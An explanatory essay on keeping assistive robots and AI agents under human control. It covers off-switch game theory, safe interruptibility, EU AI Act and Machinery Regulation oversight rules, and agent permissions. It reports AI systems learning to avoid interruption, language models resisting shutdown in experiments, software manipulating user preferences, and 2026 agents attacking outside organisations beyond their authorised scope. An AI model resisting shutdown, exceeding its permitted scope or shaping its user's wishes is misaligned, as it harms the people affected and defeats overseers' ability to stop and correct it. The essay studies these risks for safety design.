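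Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which the user errs mostly when little is at stake. With a moderate level of noise in their formula, she would allow 88% of the good drinks but under 2% of the very bad ones, and deferring would still yield about 7. This model fits a user who isn't paying full attention, but it poorly fits spasms or misread brain signals, which are no rarer when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

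### Other reasons a machine might not defer

The machine also needs a measure of how bad the bad drink is for the user. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the user first sends the machine a set of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. These choices reveal the order of her preferences but not how far apart they are. In the drinks example, software that used a value of −5 for the bad drink instead of −20 would stop deferring at an error rate of one ninth instead of one third.

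Benavoli and colleagues also analyse cases where sending a message burdens the user. If the effort of answering the arm takes 2 points from her payoff, deferring yields 6 − 12p, and the threshold falls from a third to a sixth. A machine that accurately accounts for her effort therefore has another reason not to ask.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) challenges the premises themselves. An AI system might not value learning about the user's preferences, or it might value learning but not be guaranteed to learn her actual preferences. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about relying on uncertainty. In their example, a system that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction would try to find out which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

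*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers the case where the user and the machine see different things. A robotic arm's camera might read a label that faces away from the user, which makes her veto less informative. But the difference can also favour deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows her preferences exactly may not know something she knows, for example that the cup held cleaning fluid this morning.

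A designer could make the software less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. For example, a feeding arm that was always uncertain would ask the user before every bite.

### A right to stop that does not depend on the machine's estimate

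Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the child's limited reasoning.

They are right about the adult, but the formula contains only an error rate, not the reason for the errors. Software that estimates the rate from a user's button presses can't easily tell a spasm from a bad decision, so it could treat a woman with a tremor like the toddler.

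One reply is that the user's right to stop the machine shouldn't depend on its estimate of her. If the software wrongly assigns a high probability to her wanting the drink, it also underestimates the value of asking, so it has the least reason to defer in some of the cases where she most needs to stop it. There is also a moral argument. The care-home resident who wanted her wheelchair to go where she chose, "even if it was the wrong thing", didn't base her claim to control on being a good judge.

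We could add a value v to the game for having the choice, so that deferring yields 8 + v − 12p. With v above 8, deferring always beats acting at once. But then her right depends on the machine's estimate of v. A firmer solution is to rank the stop above everything else, so that no number of points can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to serve preferences it doesn't fully know. The paper requires that blocking a shutdown instruction always be worse than some alternative. In mathematics, a scale is "non-Archimedean" if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

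*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related reason for keeping the stop out of the ordinary score. It proves that, for a broad class of problems, no single reward total can satisfy all five criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues. In these problems, switching off earns nothing from then on, while tampering with the reward makes every later step worth more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximizes its total reward therefore gains more by tampering than by switching off.

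An unconditional stop can lead to a worse result. In the example, honouring the decisions of a user who errs half the time yields 2 instead of 4. But the game has only one round. In real life, a woman who stops her drink by accident can ask for it again, so a false stop usually only delays the drink. For people who can't judge when to stop a machine, a person with the authority to decide should set the rules in advance. The machine shouldn't withdraw the stop on its own mid-action.

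### Learning from stops

A machine that keeps learning can learn to avoid being stopped without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is the more important job.

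A feeding arm could develop the same bias. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for delivering a bite and 0.6 for cutting up the next piece of food, and the user stops half the bites because she is talking to a friend. If a stopped bite counts as zero, attempting a bite is worth only 0.5 on average, so the arm learns to keep cutting. It may also learn to start bites when her hand is off the switch. A designer might try giving full credit for stopped bites. But then a bite that the arm often drops earns more if she stops it, so the arm may learn to act in ways that make her stop it.

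Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in the long run, which means its choices must approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their approach, the stop directly overrides the system's behaviour. An assistive arm, for example, withdraws as if the system had selected that movement itself, and the learning rule has to disregard the forced choice.

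Two standard learning rules differ in whether interruptions change what the system learns to prefer. Both estimate how much reward will follow each action. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available at the next step, while Sarsa uses the action the system actually takes. For a feeding arm with the spoon near the user's mouth, continuing is worth 1 and withdrawing is worth 0. If the user forces a withdrawal half the time, Sarsa values the approach at about 0.5, which is less than the value of cutting food, so the arm learns to prefer cutting. Q-learning still values the approach at about 1, so the arm keeps offering bites. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, though a small change to Sarsa fixes it. They leave open whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, without such estimates, can also be made safely interruptible.

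The proof for Q-learning also relies on conditions that a real meal doesn't meet. The system must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible once someone has swallowed the food. It must also keep trying every action, so a press can't always work during learning. In one of the proof's schedules, a press works with probability 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps.

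That would be unacceptable with a fork near someone's face. A manufacturer could instead train the arm in simulation and freeze its behaviour before selling it, but then the arm couldn't adapt to its user.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already specified the right reward, so a stop gives no information about the task. The off-switch game rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that a stop is the best evidence of what the user wants. Either can be true for a feeding arm. The user may stop it because a visitor has arrived, which it should ignore, or because the fork comes in at a painful angle, which it should learn from. After a stop, the arm could ask her whether the problem was how it moved or when. It should use her answer to change how it moves, but never to find times when she is less likely to stop it.

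### How likely resistance is, and what prevention costs

Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* with the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. In his view, Thornley's main theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request can change that preference, because the agent may care about respecting people's wishes and because the request suggests that carrying on could end badly.

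Thorstad disputes a specific claim, that AI threatens humanity's survival because people couldn't switch it off. An emphatic warning of catastrophe should change almost any agent's beliefs, but a press on a feeding arm's stop button is much weaker evidence, since the user may just want to finish a sentence. So his argument is less reassuring for everyday stops, unless the software gives weight to the request itself.

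Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that their next step would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable of the thirteen models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow it reduced avoidance to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the resistance. Assistive machines have to meet a stricter standard, though, because they must stop even for a user who can't explain herself.

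Preventing a system from resisting shutdown can also make it less useful. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends its run and collects both available coins. The neutral agent extends its run only about half the time. An assistive robot trained this way might leave it to chance whether to recharge before dinner. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss, which may be worth accepting for a very capable system. For a feeding arm, an independent stop circuit seems to solve the problem with less loss of usefulness.

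### Deferring to wishes that the machine has shaped

The off-switch game treats the user's preferences as fixed before the robot moves, but months of assistance can change them. Suppose a robotic arm picks up yoghurt more reliably than salad and therefore offers yoghurt first. After a year, its user rarely asks for anything else, even though the arm has obeyed every command and she has never needed to stop it.

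In the drinks example, deferring was worth 8 because the user rejected the one drink in five that was bad for her. If the software could persuade her to like those drinks as much as the others, she would approve them all. The value would be 10 by her new preferences but only 4 by her old ones, the same as if the software had bypassed her. Software that counts only whatever preferences she has at the time gains by changing them, and it will look perfectly deferential because she approves everything.

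In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". This rules out obvious manipulation, but "inappropriately" is hard to define. A feeding arm that offers a choice of food has to offer something first, and the order can affect what the user chooses. One test is whether she would object if she knew the reason for the order. She might not mind being offered her favourites first, but might well object if the arm started with the foods that are easiest to grip.

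Another approach is to protect what the user is able to do, whatever she currently wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines such a measure across many people into one objective, which is supposed to produce corrigibility without a separate rule.

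By this standard, the user would lose power if the arm became unable to handle salad, even if she had stopped asking for it. A change in her taste alone would not necessarily affect the measure, since she could still have salad if she wanted it. The measure can also conflict with her decisions. If she tells the arm never to fetch her wine after nine in the evening, she is deliberately giving up an option, and a machine that only maximised her options might refuse.

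*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making correctability an AI system's only goal, so that it favours actions that people can easily see, abort and reverse. In one example, an agent finds a fridge door open and may close it, because an owner who wanted the food warm can still warm it up later.

The effects of long-term assistance on the user herself may be harder to reverse. If an assistive arm has steered its every movement for two years, she may still be allowed to take over but no longer be able to steer it well. She might preserve the skill by eating an occasional meal in manual mode, if she thinks it is worth the effort.

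## The same controls in law and in software agents

The manufacturer of a feeding arm may build a poor stop button or put it out of the user's reach, and European law has detailed rules about this. No feeding arm now on sale is likely to plan a way around its stop button. Developers of software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with computer tools such as a browser or code editor, rely on similar controls, and in 2026 some agents acted outside them.

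### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. One is human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of that requirement, including amendments up to 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. They must also have five powers, which correspond fairly closely to design choices in assistive machines.

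| Power in Article 14 | Design choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide not to use the system | Activation right | The user leaves the arm idle at lunch |
| Disregard its output | Confirmation | She hears the plan and doesn't approve it |
| Override its output | Arbitration that gives her priority | She pulls the joystick back and the arm stops |
| Reverse its output | Reversibility | The arm puts the glass back on the shelf |
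| Halt it in a safe state | Reversion | The arm withdraws the fork, then stops |

An overseer may decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", and can therefore refuse a single mouthful without giving up the robot. If the machine starts by itself, such as a feeding robot that responds to chewing, the overseer needs a way to turn off the automatic start.

Disregarding an output makes most sense when the output is advice, such as a diagnosis suggested to a doctor. A person wearing an exoskeleton can't ignore it while it is moving her leg. A confirmation step helps because she hears about the movement while it is still only a proposal.

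Article 14 doesn't define an override. With the blended control described earlier, an arm can keep moving forward at 10 cm per second while the user pulls the joystick all the way back. The user's pull would be hard to call an override in the ordinary sense, though no court has had to decide, because the duty isn't in force yet.

The power to reverse covers the system's output, but not necessarily its effects. A bank can reverse an automated loan refusal by granting the loan, but a robotic arm that has spilled soup can reverse only its own movement.

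The wording on stopping is better suited to physical machines. It calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A robotic arm that freezes with a fork between someone's teeth is not in a safe state, so the wording seems to favour a short, planned retreat over cutting the power. The provider must still work out what is safe for each machine.

Article 14 contains little about what an AI system may do. It covers what people can do about the system's actions, so limits on the actions themselves have to come from other rules.

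### Who holds the powers

The AI Act gives these powers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", who may not include the person the machine is helping. A care home that uses a feeding robot is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, and it could assign oversight of the robot to a nurse. On a literal reading, the robot could comply with the Act even if the resident can't stop it, as long as the nurse can.

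The Act leaves a different gap in private homes. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a woman who uses an assistive arm in her own kitchen isn't a deployer, and nobody has a duty to assign an overseer. The provider must still build in suitable controls where technically feasible, so she would probably get a stop button, but Article 14 doesn't specify that she must be able to reach it.

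The powers also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". This allows sensible exceptions, such as an exoskeleton that finishes its step before stopping. But it might let a manufacturer argue that someone with frequent spasms shouldn't have a stop button because she would press it by accident. The UN committee that interprets the disability convention defines independence as "the freedom to choose and control", which is a good reason to read the clause more narrowly and to give the user a way to stop the system even when someone else has formal oversight.

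### Which assistive devices are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain when an AI system in a physical product is high-risk. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must require assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

Many assistive machines are medical devices under EU law, because the legal definition covers devices that compensate for a disability. The law classifies medical devices by risk, from class I (the lowest) to class III. According to a table in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* guidance (2025), reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the conditions for high-risk AI. Class I devices don't, unless they are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical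 instruments.

Powered wheelchairs and external prostheses have usually been in class I, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. Electrical muscle stimulators for treatment have usually been in class IIa or higher. Oddly, a wheelchair that steers itself along a pavement could therefore fall outside Article 14, even though a stimulator that bends a finger falls under it. The European Commission explains that the AI Act builds on a product's existing risk class and doesn't alter it, so adding AI to the wheelchair doesn't necessarily change this.

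The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act so that AI used only for non-safety aspects of "user assistance", automation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component. Under the next paragraph, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. Software that remembers which yoghurt the user likes would therefore be exempt, but software that steers a fork towards her face would not, because a malfunction could injure her.

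The Commission's draft, published two months before the amendment, illustrates the same distinction with household heating. AI that improves a gas boiler's efficiency is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating isn't, because its failure leaves people cold or raises their bill. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, says AI that controls a surgical robot or an infusion pump's dose is a safety component.

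The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028 for medical devices that qualify, and from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Both dates have been postponed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

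A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the new duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A feeding arm first sold in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without complying with Article 14. The European Commission may also relax specific duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

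### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) (the Machinery Regulation), which applies from 20 January 2027, contains the limits on action that Article 14 lacks. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This is very close to a permitted action scope. The duty applies to the control system, so a warning in the manual wouldn't satisfy it. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is somewhat unclear whether the limit covers a neural network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze.

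Several of its other rules match controls that assistive machines need:

- a machine may start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control;
- if one control does several things, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation;
- the stop control takes priority over the start control;
- where there are several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for their stop controls;
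- a fault or power cut must not make the machine drop what it is holding.

The rule on controls with several functions would fit a joystick that moves the gripper in one mode and rolls the wrist in another. The rule on control positions would let a caregiver and a user each stop the arm, whichever of them is steering. The rule on dropping things would rule out a powered hand that loses its grip on a hot drink when its battery fails.

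As an exception to the start rule, a machine in automatic mode may start without anyone's intervention if this doesn't create a hazard. A robot that times each bite from the user's chewing might qualify, depending on how well its limits near the face work. The exception doesn't depend on whether the user wanted the machine to start.

An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A feeding arm could therefore withdraw the fork before cutting the power. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine.

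Where relevant, a machine of this kind must also tell operators what it is going to do and why. The Chicago muscle-stimulation system announces "I will move fingers and arm", which describes the action vaguely and gives no reason. The Regulation defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A resident whose caregiver starts the feeding robot may be only an "exposed person", someone in the danger zone. The rule doesn't mention exposed persons, although the resident has the strongest reason to know where the fork is going.

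Under the Regulation, a person who supervises an autonomous mobile machine from a distance may also only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its surroundings. The machine may not run while the supervision link is off. The remote workers who guide the NEO robot through chores do much more, so they would probably count as drivers, who are subject to other rules.

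The Regulation may not cover NEO, because it excludes some household appliances covered by other EU laws. Assistive machines that are medical devices are still partly covered. EU medical-device law requires a device that is also machinery to meet the machinery requirements where they are more specific than its own, and references to the old machinery directive now count as references to the new Regulation.

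Before the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's high-risk duties applied in full to machinery. Now Article 14 doesn't apply to machinery directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The amendment requires the new rules to "reflect" the relevant parts of the AI Act and ensure a consistent level of protection. It doesn't set out their wording, so the exact form of the powers to override and reverse will depend on the Commission.

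### How software agents use the same controls

A software agent usually starts when someone asks it to do something. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a system that can browse websites, fill in forms and produce documents, and that the user can interrupt or take over at any time. A single request, such as "Plan my trip and book the hotel", can authorise an hour of searching, typing and clicking, far more than one push of a joystick does. Agents can also run on a schedule or start other agents, which makes it less clear what the person who made the request has approved.

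Permissions set the agent's scope. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. For example, an agent that organizes a calendar needs access to the calendar but not to payroll records. The tools for this resemble those used on a robot arm. A list can name the commands an agent may run, and a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, can limit which files and websites it can reach, much as a spatial boundary limits where the arm can move.

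Good boundaries reduce the need for confirmations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it edits files or runs most commands. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use, because the agent could act inside the sandbox without asking. The same reasoning applies to a robotic arm that may move freely over the table but must ask before approaching the user's face.

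An agent needs the user's approval for steps with serious consequences. OpenAI, for example, trains its agent to ask before a purchase. An agent trained to ask may sometimes fail to, so a payment system that blocks payments the user hasn't approved is a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), about an earlier agent, describes a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, in which the agent pauses if the user leaves the page or becomes inactive. This is a software version of the enabling switch, which allows movement only while someone holds it.

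A user can undo only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code saves checkpoints that let a user return files to an earlier state, but Anthropic says these cover only the agent's own edits, not the effects of commands it runs. Going back to a checkpoint won't restore a database that a command deleted or recall an email that it sent.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of permission requests. The company sees a risk of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Such fatigue seems likely, but the figure doesn't prove it, because a user who read every request would also approve 93% of them if that share were harmless.

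A developer could test whether people read the requests by planting a few harmful ones in a safe test environment and counting how many of them are approved. This applies the same idea as the planted errors in the Chicago experiment and the red light in the study of muscle-triggered stimulation. Without such a test, a high approval rate could mean either that the agent behaves well or that users aren't paying attention.

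Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and intervening. This may be a reasonable use of their time, but it depends on them noticing problems while the agent is working, and people often failed to do that even with a robot arm in front of them.

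Someone who gets 200 approval requests a day and spends 20 seconds reading each would need over an hour to answer them. Claude Code's auto mode hands many of these decisions to a second AI model. In Anthropic's tests, that model missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Fatigue doesn't affect the second model, but it may miss the same problems as the agent it checks, just as two triggers that use one sensor can fail together.

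EU law adds little here for now. Article 14 of the AI Act will cover an agent that screens job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It would not normally cover an agent that writes code or books holidays.

### What 2026 showed about scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also breached three outside organisations, during tests that people had set up incorrectly. None of the organisations attacked had agreed to be a target.

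In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October.

Most of these agents were doing security tests, where breaking into a computer is part of the task, so the incidents are weaker evidence about an agent that sorts invoices. They do show a gap between what people had authorised and what the agents could reach. The gap is small for an assistive arm bolted to a wheelchair, because the arm can reach only nearby objects, regardless of its software. A software agent with an internet connection can reach far more, and telling it where to stop doesn't remove its access.

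The shelved model matters because a model that tends to exceed its scope makes every mistake in setting up the external limits more dangerous. A developer needs both good limits and a reliable model, since each protects people when the other fails.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Both kinds of machine need to separate permission to start from the range of what they may do. Both work better when the limits are outside the AI model, the stop command bypasses the software that made the plan, and permissions end when the task does. In both, confirmations protect people only if they read them.

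The person supervising a software agent is in a very different position, though. A participant in the Chicago study whose neck turned when her hand should have moved could feel that something was wrong, because it was happening to her. An office worker feels nothing when an agent emails the wrong file to a customer, and the customer, who bears the harm, had no way to stop the agent.

This gets worse when many agents act quickly, because a stop button doesn't help with an action that nobody has looked at. A user can watch a robot arm, which makes one movement at a time. But if 1,200 agents each take one action every five seconds, they take 240 actions a second. If a person needs ten seconds to check each action, the company would need 2,400 people checking without a break.

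A software agent's work can also be hard to judge, even with plenty of time. Anyone can tell whether a spoon is heading for the user's mouth or cheek, but a thousand lines of new code may pass every test and still contain a flaw that only a specialist would find. As agents get better, fewer people can check their best work.

Physical machines don't always have the advantage. Someone with an insulin pump can't feel a wrong dose going in, and may notice only hours later. Software also allows an agent to practise on a copy of the database, a draft to wait overnight for a reviewer, and lost data to be restored from a backup. An exoskeleton can't wait for review in mid-stride, and an injury to the wearer's knee can't simply be undone.

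### Two views of the lesson

Some people might see physical assistance as a tested model for overseeing AI. Engineers have spent decades learning how people behave around dangerous machines, including that some clench their hands when startled. They have used this knowledge to design switches, speed limits and stop categories that don't depend on the operator being calm or clever. The Machinery Regulation shows that lawmakers can write such rules for machines that learn. Agent developers would avoid many accidents if they adopted the same practices, such as requiring a deliberate restart after every stop.

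Others might answer that these controls work only because the tasks are easy to supervise. The machine is slow and in one place, and the person at risk is usually watching. Without those conditions, a user would press the stop button only after the damage was done. On this view, the controls' success in feeding robots is almost no evidence that they would work for a thousand software agents running overnight.

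The sceptics are largely right about human supervision, and the evidence from assistive machines supports them. If people watching a dot on a screen were barely better than chance at identifying the software's goal, relying on supervision in a harder case would be unwise. "Tested" is also too strong a word, because although factory switches and insulin pumps have long records, the trials of AI-driven assistance have been short and small.

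Many of the best controls on an assistive machine don't need anyone to notice an error. A weak motor can't break a bone even if the user is asleep, and a robotic arm whose permission has expired stays still even if she forgets to switch it off. The equivalents for a software agent are an account that can't spend more than £50, access that expires when the job is finished, and a network connection that reaches only the sites the agent needs. These limits carry over to software much better than approval does, although they are harder to get right there, because a designer can easily measure an arm's reach but has no such simple way to find everything an agent can access.
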